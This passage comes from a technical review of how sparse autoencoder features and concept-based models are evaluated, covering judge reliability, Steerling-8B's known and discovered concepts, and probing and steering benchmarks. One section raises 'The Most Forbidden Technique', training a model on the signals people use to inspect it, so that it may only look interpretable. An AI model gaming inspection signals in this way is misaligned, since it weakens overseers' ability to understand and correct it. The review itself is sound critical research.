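which has a cosine similarity of 0.6 with the feature. In Gemma 2 2B's 2,304 dimensions, two random directions typically have a similarity of only about 0.02.

The strict versions did worse. The frozen decoder explained 58% of the variance and the frozen encoder 60%. Their RAVEL scores were about 0.6, compared with 0.72 to 0.74 for the fully trained autoencoder.

The frozen encoder is the most relevant check for automated interpretability, because detection depends only on when a latent is active, which the encoder determines. Only about 30% of the frozen encoder's latents scored above 0.7. A dictionary with a frozen decoder can still learn latents that activate on describable inputs, so its high score may be accurate. But because a frozen decoder can fit with a high score, such a score is no evidence that the latent's direction, which researchers use for steering and vocabulary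 projection, is meaningful.

The sparse probing results are more worrying. At an average of 225 active latents, the autoencoder with a frozen decoder scored 0.70, the same as the fully trained one, and the autoencoder with a frozen encoder scored 0.65. Among tens of thousands of latents, some will match a label by chance. Korznikov and colleagues present their results as a criticism of how researchers evaluate autoencoders, not of the autoencoders themselves.

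### How stable the judges are

A useful score should also stay about the same when researchers change details that shouldn't matter. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (van der Ben, Roch and colleagues, 2026) varied four parts of the pipeline and measured the *intraclass correlation*, the share of the variation in scores that comes from stable differences between features. A value below 0.5 counts as poor.

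| What changed | Detection, Pythia 160M | Detection, Apertus 8B | Fuzzing, Pythia 160M | Fuzzing, Apertus 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wording of the description | 0.82 | 0.93 | 0.24 | 0.27 |
| Model that wrote the description | 0.75 | 0.85 | 0.30 | 0.13 |
| Collection of text | 0.15 | 0.41 | 0.08 | 0.02 |
| Random choice of examples | 0.18 | 0.07 | 0.35 | 0.16 |

Fuzzing agreed best with people's ratings in the study by Paulo and colleagues, but here it was unreliable in every condition. Detection scores hardly depended on the wording, but a new random sample of examples changed which features scored well. The effect of changing the text is harder to interpret, because a feature for legal language may really behave differently on computer code.

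The averages were much steadier. On Pythia, the mean detection score stayed between 0.655 and 0.688 across four text collections. The low intraclass correlation makes it risky to pick the "most interpretable" features from one run, but it doesn't mean that the judge answers at random, because the correlation can also be low when most features have similar scores. Together, the four pipeline choices accounted for more variation than the design of the autoencoder, so any comparison between curated and discovered concepts needs the same text, sampling and judge for both.

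The way researchers build a test can also reveal the answers. *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (Chen, 2026) examined fuzzing results stored on Neuronpedia, a public website for browsing features. Snippets that didn't activate a feature had 3.6 marked tokens on average, while those that did had 1.9. A rule that only counted marks, and was given the number in the non-activating snippets, reached a balanced accuracy of 0.969 on 500 features from GPT-2 small. The language-model judges, which read the descriptions, reached 0.838.

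The judges don't seem to have used this shortcut, since matching the marks between the two groups left one judge's score unchanged. Chen also tested another judge on natural passages without such clues. Its predicted strengths correlated with the true ones at 0.331 when it read the right descriptions and at 0.013 when it read shuffled ones. So the descriptions do contain information, and Chen doesn't show that published rankings are wrong. But a score of 0.84 means little without knowing what a rule that ignores the description would score. SAEBench avoids this particular shortcut because its detection test shows the judge unmarked text.

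### Near misses and shared descriptions

Random snippets seldom reveal that a description is too broad. Suppose the latent for British spelling is in fact active only on words ending in *-our*. A random sample would rarely include other British spellings, such as "analyse" or "tonnes". If all 50 non-activating snippets contained such words and the judge wrongly predicted activation on 30 of them, it would correctly reject only 40%. Balanced accuracy would then fall from 0.85 to 0.60 for the same latent and description.

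Researchers call such near misses *hard negatives*. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) chooses them from snippets where the latent is inactive but another latent with a similar decoder direction is active. It also has two language models test each other's descriptions, which reduces the risk that a model favours its own phrasing. In their survey, Lamsiyah and colleagues regard successful prediction on unseen text as moderate evidence for a description. For stronger evidence, they ask for hard negatives and a description that distinguishes the feature from similar ones.

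A description can be accurate and still fail to distinguish one feature from another. McCann (2026), in *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability*, examined 722 latents from Gemma 2 2B and Pythia 70M that experts had labelled by hand. The latents had only 235 different labels, and 82% of them shared a label with at least one other latent. The most common label, "plural nouns", applied to 101 latents. The experts' notes often gave further detail, such as that a latent was active mainly in algebra or scientific writing, but the labels did not include it.

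These figures probably overstate the problem for a typical dictionary. Many of the labels concern grammatical number, so the sample covers a narrow range of subjects. The latents also come from two models and many layers, and a model may well represent plural nouns in several layers. Within one layer, though, two latents with the same label would leave a researcher unsure which one to use.

McCann proposes a *discrimination score* to detect this. A judge reads the description and two texts, one that activates the latent but not a similar one, and one that does the reverse. The score is the share of pairs in which the judge picks the first text as the better match. If both latents respond to plural nouns but one does so only in algebra, the description "plural nouns" should score about 0.5 and "plural nouns in algebra" close to 1. McCann hasn't yet tried the score on real latents. The Atlas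 concepts would have an advantage over raw discovered ones on such a test, because Guide Labs merged concepts with similar descriptions before training the model.

A latent may score badly on a test of its description either because it has no coherent theme or because the language model that wrote the description missed the theme. *Evaluating SAE Interpretability Without Explanations* (Paulo and Belrose, 2026) therefore assesses latents without writing descriptions. This method can compare the latents themselves, but it can't show whether a researcher's name for a latent is correct.

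## Known and discovered concepts compared inside one model

Steerling-8B has 33,732 curated concepts, which Guide Labs calls *known*, and 101,196 discovered ones, which it also calls *unknown*. The company could therefore compare the two kinds within one model.

### The concept module

Steerling-8B is a diffusion language model, trained to predict hidden tokens in a text from the visible ones. It generates text in blocks of 64 tokens and can fill the positions within a block in any order.

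At each position, the transformer layers produce a final activation h, a list of 4,096 numbers. An ordinary model would multiply h by the output matrix straight away. Madsen and colleagues inserted a *concept module* that first splits it into three parts:

h = k̂ + û + ε

Here k̂ is the part made of known concepts, û is the part made of discovered concepts, and ε is the residual. Two small networks, the known head and the unknown head, read h and give every concept a strength between 0 and 1. If known concept i has strength kᵢ and direction Kᵢ, and discovered concept j has strength uⱼ and direction Uⱼ, then

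k̂ = k₁K₁ + k₂K₂ + …

û = u₁U₁ + u₂U₂ + …

ε = h − k̂ − û

Multiplying each part by the output matrix splits the score of any token y in the same way:

ℓ_y = k̂ · W_y + û · W_y + ε · W_y

This split is exact for any set of concepts, because the residual ε contains whatever the concepts leave out. Even random directions would give an exact split, with nearly all of the prediction in the residual. The share of the prediction that the concepts account for is therefore more informative than exactness. To encourage the model to use the concepts, Madsen and colleagues applied dropout to the residual, at a rate of 10% in the main training run and 30% later.

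The number of discovered concepts created a storage problem. A full table of their directions would need 101,196 × 4,096, or about 415 million, numbers. The team instead wrote the table as a product of two smaller ones:

U = AB

A has 256 numbers for each discovered concept, and B has 256 directions of 4,096 numbers each. Together they contain only about 27 million numbers, but every discovered direction has to be a mixture of the same 256 directions. The known concepts have a full table, so their directions are not restricted in this way. The finished model uses at most 32 known and 128 discovered concepts at any one position.

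### Learning from labels on whole chunks

Atlas labels apply to whole chunks of text, but the known head gives a separate strength at every token. To compare the two, the *concept loss* treats the strengths as probabilities and calculates the chance that the concept is present in at least one of the chunk's hidden tokens:

k_chunk = 1 − (1 − k at token 1)(1 − k at token 2)(1 − k at token 3)…

If the strengths at three hidden tokens are 0.1, 0.2 and 0.9, the result is 1 − 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.1, or about 0.93. One strong response is enough, so the model can learn for itself which tokens express the concept. With n known concepts, the loss for a chunk is

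L_concept = −(1/n) Σ [y ln k_chunk + (1 − y) ln(1 − k_chunk)]

where the sum runs over the concepts, and y is 1 if the chunk has the label and 0 if it doesn't. A missing label therefore counts as evidence of absence, even if Atlas overlooked the concept.

On held-out text this loss is 0.002, close to the roughly 0.0022 that a model would get by always guessing the average rate. Both losses are low because Atlas gives a chunk only about eight labels out of 33,732, so nearly all the correct answers are "no". The low loss is therefore weak evidence of accurate detection. Guide Labs' release announcement, *Steerling-8B* (2026), gives a more informative figure, an AUC of 96.2% for detecting known concepts.

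### Learning from what the labels leave over

The discovered concepts have no labels, so Madsen and colleagues trained the unknown head on a remainder. They added up the directions of the concepts that Atlas had assigned to the chunk and subtracted the sum from the activation:

k̂* = sum of Kᵢ over the labelled concepts

û* = h − k̂*

The *reconstruction loss* is the average squared distance between this remainder and the unknown head's output:

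L_rec = average of ‖û − û*‖²

This resembles the training of a sparse autoencoder, except that the labelled concepts have already taken their share of the activation.

How much of h is left for the unknown head to reproduce depends on how good the labels are. Suppose h is (3, 1) and the chunk expresses one known concept with direction (2, 0). If Atlas labelled the concept, the unknown head has to reproduce only the remaining (1, 1). If Atlas missed it, the unknown head has to reproduce all of (3, 1), so it has to learn the known concept's direction as well.

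Because the labels cover whole chunks, k̂* is also the same at every token in a chunk. In a passage about fishing, the labelled part is the same for "the" as for "lure", so the discovered concepts have to account for everything that distinguishes the two words. This may be why several of the published discovered concepts concern word forms, such as variants of "the" or tokens that begin with a tab.

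Reconstruction alone would let the unknown head repeat information that the known concepts already carry. The *independence loss* discourages this:

L_indep = ‖ΨᵀΦ‖² / (d²(N − 1))

Φ is a table of the known parts k̂ at N hidden tokens, with each column's average subtracted. Ψ is the same table for the discovered parts û, and d is 4,096. Multiplying the tables compares every entry of k̂ with every entry of û. The loss is the scaled sum of the squared results, and it is zero if no entry of k̂ tends to rise or fall with any entry of û.

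The loss detects only linear relationships. Suppose an entry of k̂ takes the values −1, 0 and 1 equally often, and an entry of û is always its square. The first entry determines the second, but their covariance is zero, so the pair adds nothing to the loss. The loss also depends on scale. Doubling û quadruples the loss, although û and k̂ are no more closely related than before.

The full training objective adds these losses to the ordinary loss for predicting hidden tokens:

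L = L_LM + λ₁L_concept + λ₂L_rec + λ₃L_indep

In the main training run, the reconstruction and independence losses changed only the unknown head, so the discovered concepts had to fit around the known ones.

Both heads make poor estimates early in training, so Madsen and colleagues often predicted tokens from k̂* and û* instead of the heads' own output, a technique called *teacher forcing*. This also limits leakage, because the token-prediction loss can't push extra information into a known concept's strength when that strength comes from the labels.

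### The two heads become entangled

The main run covered 1.2 trillion tokens. The independence loss stayed low for most of the run. It rose sharply in the final third, peaking at around 2.7, as the known and discovered parts began to carry overlapping information.

Madsen and colleagues attributed the rise to two schedules. The typical share of hidden tokens was climbing from 20% to 80%, which left the model little context. Over the same period, teacher forcing had fallen to its lowest levels, so predictions relied more on the heads' own estimates. This explanation is plausible, but it rests on timing, and the two changes happened at the same time. The problem had not shown up in the team's smaller trial runs.

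Another 150 billion tokens of mid-training partly fixed the problem. The team went back to hiding a random share of the tokens, from none to all, and phased out teacher forcing. They also added a second independence term to discourage the residual from repeating what was in the known part. The independence loss fell from 1.907 to 1.546, but rose to 2.863 when they trained the model to follow instructions, higher than the peak that had prompted the repair. Some of that increase could reflect larger concept contributions rather than a closer relationship, since the loss depends on size and the concepts' share of the prediction also rose.

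The result of 1.546 is better than one forecast but worse than another. Madsen and colleagues fitted trends to smaller models and extrapolated them to Steerling-8B. A fit based on compute alone predicted 2.16, and they present the actual value as better than expected. A second fit, which treated model size and training data separately and matched the small models more closely, predicted 0.62. The full-size model is about two and a half times as entangled as this fit predicted.

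This means the discovered set includes more than the concepts the labels missed. Some of it probably duplicates parts of the known set.

### The scores

In February 2026, Guide Labs scored the known and discovered concepts with the analytical coherence score, the harmonic mean of separation, concentration and coherence. The company also had a language model rate each concept from its label and top tokens, on a scale of 0 to 10, for three other qualities, including *crispness*, or how sharply defined the concept seems.

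| Measure | Known concepts | Discovered concepts |
|---|---|---|
| Analytical coherence score | Centred at 0.35–0.45 | Centred at 0.20–0.30 |
| Crispness | Mostly 7–8 | Mostly 7–8 |
| Usefulness | Peak at 5–7 | Peak at 5–7 |
| Controversiality | Mostly 0–2 | Mostly 0–2 |

Known concepts tend to have higher analytical scores than discovered ones, but the two distributions overlap substantially. Guide Labs published only histograms, without averages or spreads, so readers can only guess the size of the overlap. If the discovered scores followed a bell curve with a mean of 0.25 and a standard deviation of 0.1, about 6,800 discovered concepts would score above 0.40, roughly the middle of the known range. Thousands of discovered concepts could therefore be as coherent as a typical known one, even though the discovered average is lower.

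Guide Labs concludes that the discovered concepts aren't filler, which is reasonable at least for a good part of the set. It accepts that they are less analytically coherent than the known concepts, but suggests that the gap "might reflect the absence of curated supervision" rather than a fundamental difference in quality. This suggestion is harder to assess, because the two sets differ in several other ways.

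### Other explanations for the gap

One difference is that only the known concepts had to pass the Atlas coherence filter, which rejected about a fifth of the candidates. This probably explains only part of the gap. Assuming the same bell curve, removing the lowest-scoring fifth of the discovered concepts would raise their average from 0.25 to about 0.29. The Atlas filter was less direct, because it rated groups of tags rather than the model's directions.

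The two heads also covered different material. Atlas concepts began as tags a language model wrote to describe text, so most of them are topics that words can express. The discovered concepts had to account for whatever was left, including grammar, formatting, fragments of words and errors in the labels. Concepts could describe this remainder accurately and still promote tokens with little meaning in common. In that case the gap would come from the subject matter, and a second team of labellers working on the same remainder might not do much better.

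The restriction to 256 shared directions could also lower the scores. If those directions were chosen at random, the space they span would capture only about √(256/4,096), or a quarter, of the length of an arbitrary row of the output matrix. No discovered concept could have a cosine similarity above about 0.25 with that row's token, while a known concept could match its direction exactly. Training picks the 256 directions to suit the data, so the real limit is higher. In tests at 1 billion parameters, the restriction did not reduce capability and only slightly reduced the concepts' share of the prediction, but these results don't show how it affects the lists of promoted tokens.

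The same restriction weakens another piece of evidence. Guide Labs plotted all the directions on a two-dimensional map and found the known and discovered concepts in distinct but adjacent regions, which it took as confirmation that they are structurally different. But one set can spread through all 4,096 dimensions and the other through only 256, so the two could appear separate on a map even if they represented the same kinds of things.

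Known concepts were also trained more directly to promote the right tokens. The short steering phases during mid-training rewarded the model for putting probability on the words most typical of a known concept, and discovered concepts had no equivalent. The team also blocked the token-prediction loss from adjusting the unknown head during mid-training, so the discovered concepts learned only to reconstruct the remainder and stay independent. The steering phases may have had little effect, however. Madsen and colleagues had a language model rate, from 1 to 5, how well each known concept's top tokens matched its Atlas label, and the average rose only from 3.73 to 3.77 over mid-training.

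The number of discovered concepts may also matter. The model has three times as many discovered concepts as known ones, and when the team tried five times as many in a smaller model, no metric improved. This suggests the model already had more discovered concepts than it needed, and the surplus could pull the average down.

Some of the gap might come from the lengths of the directions rather than their meaning. Up to 128 discovered concepts make up the remainder at each position, while up to 32 known concepts make up the labelled part. If the two parts were equally long, and the directions within each were perpendicular and equally strong, each discovered contribution would be half as long as each known one. Some ways of calculating concentration give a shorter direction a lower score even when it ranks the tokens in the same order. If a concept scored 0.4 on all three measures, lowering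 its concentration to 0.14 would reduce the harmonic mean to 0.25. That drop would match the whole reported gap without changing any word in the concept's list.

Researchers could test the effect of supervision directly by training the same model twice, the second time without labels for a random half of the Atlas concepts. If the model rediscovered those concepts with lower scores, supervision would probably explain the difference, provided both heads had the same capacity. Without such a test, the comparison is evidence that Steerling-8B's two sets of concepts differ, but not of why they differ.

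### Why the judge saw little difference

The rating procedure favours the discovered concepts, so the equal ratings for crispness and usefulness may not mean that the analytical gap is unimportant. Atlas named each known concept before training, so if the model failed to learn the concept, the name would fit its top tokens badly. Guide Labs named each discovered concept after looking at its top tokens, then showed the judge both the name and those tokens. A name written to fit a list will usually fit it, and a plausible name can make a loose list look like a clear concept.

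Guide Labs' other demonstration has the same weakness. Visitors to its website can match five concept names, such as "SQL Query Keywords", to five shuffled lists of tokens, and the company argues that the obvious matches show how well the model organises its concepts. But matching would be fairly easy for any five lists with different themes if each name came from its list. A stronger test would be to name a concept from some of its tokens, or from the text that activates it, and then ask a judge to recognise tokens of that concept that weren't used to name it.

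The judge also couldn't see two of the three things the analytical score measures, because a list of top tokens doesn't show how far those tokens stand above the rest of the vocabulary (separation) or how sharply the preference peaks (concentration). If the discovered concepts were weaker only in these two respects, they would get a lower analytical score but similar ratings for their lists, which is what Guide Labs found. But the same pattern would appear if the discovered lists were less coherent and their names made them seem more coherent to the judge. The published results don't show which explanation is correct.

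All of this evidence comes from one model and from Guide Labs, the company that sells access to it. The company illustrated its results with 50 discovered concepts and didn't explain how it chose them. It has released the model's weights, so other researchers could repeat the comparison with blind labels and separate scores for each measure.

### Whether the concepts do any work

A more basic objection is that Steerling-8B's concepts might have no causal effect on its decisions. A forum post that shares the announcement's title, *Steerling-8B*, describes the design as roughly a diffusion model with a sparse autoencoder before the output. It argues that aligning the autoencoder with labelled concepts is an example of "The Most Forbidden Technique", a name for training a model on the signals people use to inspect it. Such training could make the model look interpretable even if its concepts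 had no such effect. The post is short, and its author invites corrections.

The architecture provides part of the answer, because removing an active concept from the sum must change the scores of the tokens it promotes or suppresses. Guide Labs also reports that the concept module supplies more than 84% of the contribution to token scores, and that removing the residual has only a small effect on several benchmarks.

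The 84% is weaker evidence than it sounds. The measure is

(|k̂ · W_y| + |û · W_y|) / (|k̂ · W_y| + |û · W_y| + |ε · W_y|)

and the vertical bars discard the signs. If the known part contributes 5 to a token's score, the discovered part −5 and the residual 1, the concepts cancel out and the whole score comes from the residual. The measure would still credit the concepts with 91%. It also combines the two kinds of concept. The known ones could supply a twentieth of the total and the discovered ones most of the rest, and the result would look the same. Removing the residual is a better test because it would expose cancellation, although it doesn't separate the two kinds either. Madsen and colleagues also found that a model trained without a residual was enough less capable that they kept it.

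Steering gives more direct evidence about the known concepts. After the main training run, adding a concept's direction to the activations in the later layers raised the judge's average score for expressing the concept from almost zero to 1.072 out of 2, across 72 random concepts. But roughly a third of the concepts, mainly rarer ones, never became active in the concept module however strongly the team injected them. The average reached 1.247 after mid-training, which trained the model specifically to respond to such injections. These results show that the concepts can change the output, but not that the model's normal decisions depend on them in the way their names suggest.

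The concepts' weak point is their names, which can leave out some of what a concept encodes. Guide Labs demonstrated its chat product by asking it to describe a computer scientist. The description was noticeably male, and suppressing a concept called "Person-Role Nouns" made it gender-neutral. The name doesn't refer to gender, so a user reading a list of active concepts wouldn't have known to change this one. Madsen and colleagues acknowledge this problem and give the hypothetical example of a concept named "sports" that also carries information about gender. Its contribution to the output would be correct, but its description would be incomplete. None of their four interpretability metrics directly measures this kind of leakage, and ending teacher forcing removed one protection against it.

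The concept module also explains only the last step. It shows which concepts turn the final activation into token scores, but not how the transformer layers produced that activation. Madsen and colleagues say they don't claim to make the whole model understandable. The objection is therefore wrong if it means that the concepts have no effect, but it is a good reason not to read a list of active concepts as an account of the model's reasoning.

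### Similar measures in image models

Researchers who study image classifiers have compared more models, but they use some of the same words for different things.

| Word | Guide Labs | Alshami and colleagues | Cagliyan and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coherence | Similarity in meaning of the promoted tokens | Similarity of the image regions linked to a concept | Not used |
| Separation | Preference for certain tokens over the rest | Not used | Distance between the concept lists of different classes |
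| Purity | Not used | How uniquely one learned concept matches a labelled one | Similarity between a class's concepts and its name |

Alshami, Agnihotri and colleagues (2026) found in *CBM-Bench* that training concepts with labels doesn't guarantee that they are coherent. They located the parts of each image that a concept responded to and used a separate vision model to measure how similar those parts were. Six designs trained with concept labels scored between 46% and 52% on photographs of birds, and between 34% and 40% on a dataset with smaller parts. Models with discovered concepts also generally scored low. Among these, a Matryoshka sparse autoencoder had the highest average and the widest spread, from completely incoherent concepts to highly coherent ones. The two groups' scores aren't directly comparable, because the study located the image regions differently for each.

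High coherence can also be misleading, because a concept for a bird's wing that always responded to the whole bird would have consistent regions and still be wrong. The labelled models often had this problem. They predicted concepts with high accuracy, but much of their evidence lay outside the part of the image the concept described.

The same study shows how much a result can depend on the measure. All the models with discovered concepts seemed highly polysemantic when a vision-language model described the image regions in words, but most of the concepts seemed to have one meaning when Alshami and colleagues grouped the regions by visual similarity. They prefer the visual measure, partly because it agrees with earlier user studies of the same models.

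*Caption Bottleneck Models* (Cagliyan, Ozdemir and colleagues, 2026) reports that discovered concepts performed better than concepts proposed in advance. The system writes captions for images, removes class names, and trains a text classifier on the remaining text. It then extracts the phrases that most affect the classifier's decisions. On 200 bird species, a language model judged 92% of these phrases to be associated with the right species, compared with 86% for a list that another language model had proposed in advance. The discovered phrases also had higher separation (0.16 against 0.07), while purity was the same for both lists (0.52). When the researchers put each list into the same classifier and allowed about five concepts per decision, the discovered list gave slightly higher accuracy (76.3% against 75.8%).

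A third method, HybridCBM, combines a prepared list of concepts with learned ones. It had by far the highest separation, 0.80, but only 46% of its concepts passed the judge's test. Cagliyan and colleagues attribute the high separation partly to a training term that pushes concepts apart.

The caption result shows that discovered concepts aren't always less coherent than curated ones, but it doesn't carry over easily to language models. The prepared list came from a language model, not from bird experts. The discovered concepts were also phrases from the start, taken from captions a model wrote for people to read, whereas a direction inside Steerling-8B becomes a phrase only when someone names it.

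## Discovered features against supervised directions on tasks

Steerling-8B's discovered concepts are hard to judge because nobody knows which concepts the set ought to contain. Discovered concepts are easier to judge when a task requires a known concept. Researchers can then build a direction for that concept from labelled examples, look for a sparse autoencoder latent that does the same job, and see which works better on the same model. An autoencoder learns its directions without labels, but researchers often use labels to choose among its latents, and how they choose greatly affects the results.

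### A supervised dictionary as a yardstick

In *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control*, Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2025) built a supervised counterpart to an autoencoder's dictionary for a single task. They gave GPT-2 Small sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a book to", which the model should continue with "Mary". Earlier research had shown that the model relies on the recipient's name, the giver's name and which of the two comes first.

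The supervised dictionary has one vector for each possible value of each fact. For the recipient Mary, the vector is

u_Mary = average activation when the recipient is Mary − average activation over all sentences

Each vector is a difference in means, with the full set of sentences as the comparison group. An activation is approximately the overall average plus three of these vectors, one for each fact. Suppose the overall average is (2, 1), and the average is (2.6, 1.2) when Mary is the recipient and (1.7, 1.4) when John is. Then u_Mary is (0.6, 0.2) and u_John is (−0.3, 0.4). To change the recipient from Mary to John, a researcher adds u_John − u_Mary, or (−0.9, 0.2). A vector always has the same strength, which suits names because a name is either the recipient or not.

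Makelov and colleagues tested whether editing one fact in an activation led to the same next token as using the activation from a real sentence in which that fact was different. An autoencoder edit could remove one latent and add another, just as the supervised edit swapped one vector for another. They also measured how much of the activation each edit replaced, because a dictionary with a separate latent for every combination of names and order, about 100,000 in all, could otherwise pass by replacing the whole activation without separating the three facts.

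Among autoencoders trained on the task's own sentences, the ReLU design was much worse than the supervised dictionary, while Gated and especially TopK autoencoders were competitive. ReLU autoencoders trained on general web text did even worse than those trained on the task's sentences. But the conditions favored TopK. The researchers set it to three active latents to match the three facts, and it was most competitive when an algorithm used the activation that the edit was meant to produce to choose the latents, instead of choosing those that best matched the names.

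### Probing with scarce, unbalanced or noisy labels

An ordinary probe can learn a direction from plenty of good labels, but when labels are few or faulty, a ready-made list of meaningful latents might keep it from fitting noise. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues tested this idea in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025) on 113 datasets of yes-or-no questions, such as whether a headline appeared on the front page or an athlete played basketball. They mainly used activations from layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B, taken at the last token of each text, and repeated the core tests on Llama 3.1 8B.

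Each SAE probe was a logistic regression on latents selected in the same way as in SAEBench's sparse probing test, but with 16 or 128 latents kept. The baselines were five kinds of classifier on the raw activations, including logistic regression, nearest neighbours and a small neural network. The SAE probes and the baselines used the same training examples and the same token.

In their main comparison, Kantamneni and colleagues imitated a researcher who picks the method with the best AUC on validation data and then applies it to test data. They did this with and without SAE probes among the options. With up to 1,024 training examples, an SAE probe was picked for 14 of the 113 datasets, and including SAE probes slightly lowered the average test score. SAE probes also brought no meaningful improvement with as few as two training examples, or when positive examples made up anywhere from 5% to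 95% of the data.

To test the effect of noisy labels, the team flipped up to half of the training labels. The validation labels were then unreliable too, so they compared one SAE probe directly with logistic regression, but it did no better. SAE probes often did worse than logistic regression on eight datasets where the test texts differed from the training texts, for example because the team had translated them.

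Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported a similar result in March 2025. It trained probes to detect harmful intent in users' prompts, and the SAE probes generalised worse to new kinds of prompts than ordinary linear probes. Training the autoencoder on chat data closed only about half the gap. These results contributed to the team's decision to reduce its fundamental research on sparse autoencoders. The two studies aren't fully independent, because Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda worked on both.

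Latents that perform worse than a probe may still be meaningful. Kantamneni and colleagues point out that even a dictionary of the model's true features might give a probe only a mild advantage.

One of their results does favour the latents. CoLA is a collection of sentences labelled as grammatical or ungrammatical. One latent seemed to respond to ungrammatical text but often did not match the labels. The team had three language models vote on 1,000 of the sentences, and the vote differed from the label for a quarter of them. On held-out sentences where the vote and label differed, a classifier based on this one latent matched the vote considerably more often than logistic regression did.

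This is an advantage of learning directions without labels, because wrong labels can affect which latent a researcher chooses but not what the latent responds to. But the two methods were about equally accurate across all the held-out sentences, so the latent must have done worse on the correctly labelled ones. Logistic regression also flagged many of the mislabelled sentences.

### How the baseline changes the result

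In 2024, researchers at Anthropic reported that classifiers built on SAE latents slightly outperformed classifiers built on raw activations. They used a single dataset, and for both classifiers they took the maximum of each latent or activation entry over all the tokens in a text, instead of its value at the last token.

That sounds fair, but it favours the latents. A latent's maximum shows whether its feature appeared anywhere in the text. A single entry of a raw activation mixes many features, so its maximum says little about any of them. Kantamneni and colleagues built a stronger baseline that learns which tokens to look at:

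score = α₁(x₁ · v) + α₂(x₂ · v) + α₃(x₃ · v) + …

Here xₜ is the activation at token t, and v is a direction for the concept. The weights α add up to 1, and each depends on how far the token's activation extends along a second learned direction, q. The choice of baseline changed how often SAE probes won:

| SAE probe | Baseline | Datasets on which the SAE probe won |
|---|---|---|
| Last token | Last token | 2.2% |
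| Maximum over tokens | Last token | 19.6% |
| Better of the two on validation data | Better of last token and learned weighting on validation data | 8.7% |

The stronger baseline therefore removed more than half of the wins, but not all of them.

Jack Gallifant and colleagues also reported in 2025 that SAE classifiers beat ordinary ones, in their case on safety-related datasets. Their SAE classifiers used the whole dictionary of latents from many tokens, with each latent reduced to on or off, while their baselines used only one token. Lamsiyah and colleagues think the baseline only partly explains the disagreement, because the studies also differed in their data, models and ways of selecting latents.

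Latents were also useful for controlling a model's behaviour in a 2024 study by Karvonen and colleagues. When labelled data was scarce, switching off latents was more effective than baseline methods at stopping a model from writing regular expressions, which are patterns for searching text. However, this result covers only one behaviour, and Kantamneni and colleagues note that the positive case studies vary in how rigorous their baselines are.

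### Detecting and steering 500 concepts

Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AxBench*, compared methods on a much larger set of concepts. They studied the chat versions of Gemma 2 2B and 9B, and for each of two layers in each model they sampled 500 written labels of Gemma Scope latents to use as concepts. GPT-4o-mini wrote texts that expressed each concept. The supervised methods trained on 144 examples per concept, half of them positive.

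The detection test included hard negatives that used a related word in a different sense. In the steering test, each method pushed the model towards a concept while the model answered ordinary instructions. A judge model graded how well the answer expressed the concept, followed the instruction and read as fluent text, each from 0 to 2, and the final score was the harmonic mean. These are averages over the four sites:

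| Method | Detection (AUC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoRA | Not tested | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference in means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| SAE latent chosen by its written label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE latent chosen with the training examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| Word counts | 0.914 | Not tested |

LoRA fine-tunes the model through small additions to its weights. ReFT-r1, which Wu and colleagues introduced, learns one direction for both detection and steering.

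The two SAE rows use the same dictionaries. Choosing latents with the training examples instead of written labels closed 90% of the gap in detection between the autoencoder and the difference in means, so most of the poor detection score came from inaccurate labels, not from missing latents. The high scores are less impressive, though, because a classifier that only counts words did almost as well as the better-chosen latents. Vocabulary alone was enough to sort most of the synthetic texts.

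Choosing latents with examples improved detection but not steering, where those latents did slightly worse than the others. The supervised linear probe was also among the best detectors but steered worse than the latents, much like the truth probes that Marks and Tegmark tested.

Taking the concepts from the autoencoder's own labels gives every concept a corresponding latent, but it can still put the autoencoder at a disadvantage. If a label is wrong, the latent is tested on a concept it doesn't represent, while the supervised methods learn that concept from correct examples. Wu and colleagues accept that poor labels explain at least part of the autoencoders' results.

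### Choosing latents by their effect

A latent that responds to a concept may not produce that concept when strengthened. Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, describe a latent that was active on the word "primary" and whose projected tokens were forms of the same word. When they strengthened it, the model repeated "school", as if it were continuing from "primary". Another latent had forms of "hair" as its top projected tokens, although those weren't the tokens that activated it most. Strengthening this one produced a coherent sentence about a girl with messy hair.

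They therefore chose latents by an *output score*. They strengthened each latent while the model read the neutral prompt "In my experience," and looked at the latent's top 20 projected tokens. If the highest-ranked of these had probability p and rank r in a vocabulary of V tokens, they computed

(1 − r/V) × p

and subtracted the value without the intervention. Because the unmodified value is close to zero on a neutral prompt, this takes only one run of the model per latent and no labelled examples. High output scores were most common in the last third of the layers.

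The team then repeated the AxBench steering test on Gemma 2 9B:

| Method | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| SAE, reported by Wu and colleagues | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| SAE, rerun with all latents | 0.293 | 0.387 |
| SAE, rerun with output scores of at least 0.1 | 0.546 | 0.470 |
| Difference in means, reported by Wu and colleagues | 0.322 | 0.158 |
| ReFT-r1, reported by Wu and colleagues | 0.630 | 0.401 |

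Arad and colleagues describe a two- to threefold improvement over the scores Wu and colleagues reported. The filter's improvement over Arad and colleagues' own unfiltered rerun was smaller, a factor of 1.9 at layer 20 and 1.2 at layer 31. At layer 31, about three-quarters of the increase over the originally reported score came from rerunning the test. Arad and colleagues suggest that different instructions or an unstable judge could explain the rerun's higher score. They didn't rerun the supervised methods, whose scores might also have risen.

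The filter also drops a concept when its latent scores badly, instead of finding a better latent for it. The filtered average therefore covers only the concepts whose latents scored well, while the supervised averages cover all of them. The results show that the output score helps predict which latents will steer well, but they do not show that autoencoders match supervised methods on an arbitrary concept.

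Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, replaced the written labels with tags from Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer forums. They measured the share of each post's tokens on which a latent was active and predicted a tag when this share passed a threshold. After removing rare tags and latents with low output scores, they kept the 50 best-matching latent-tag pairs. On several forums, steering Gemma 2 9B with these latents did about as well as LoRA had in AxBench, but not as well as prompting. Selecting latents without the output score made only a modest difference.

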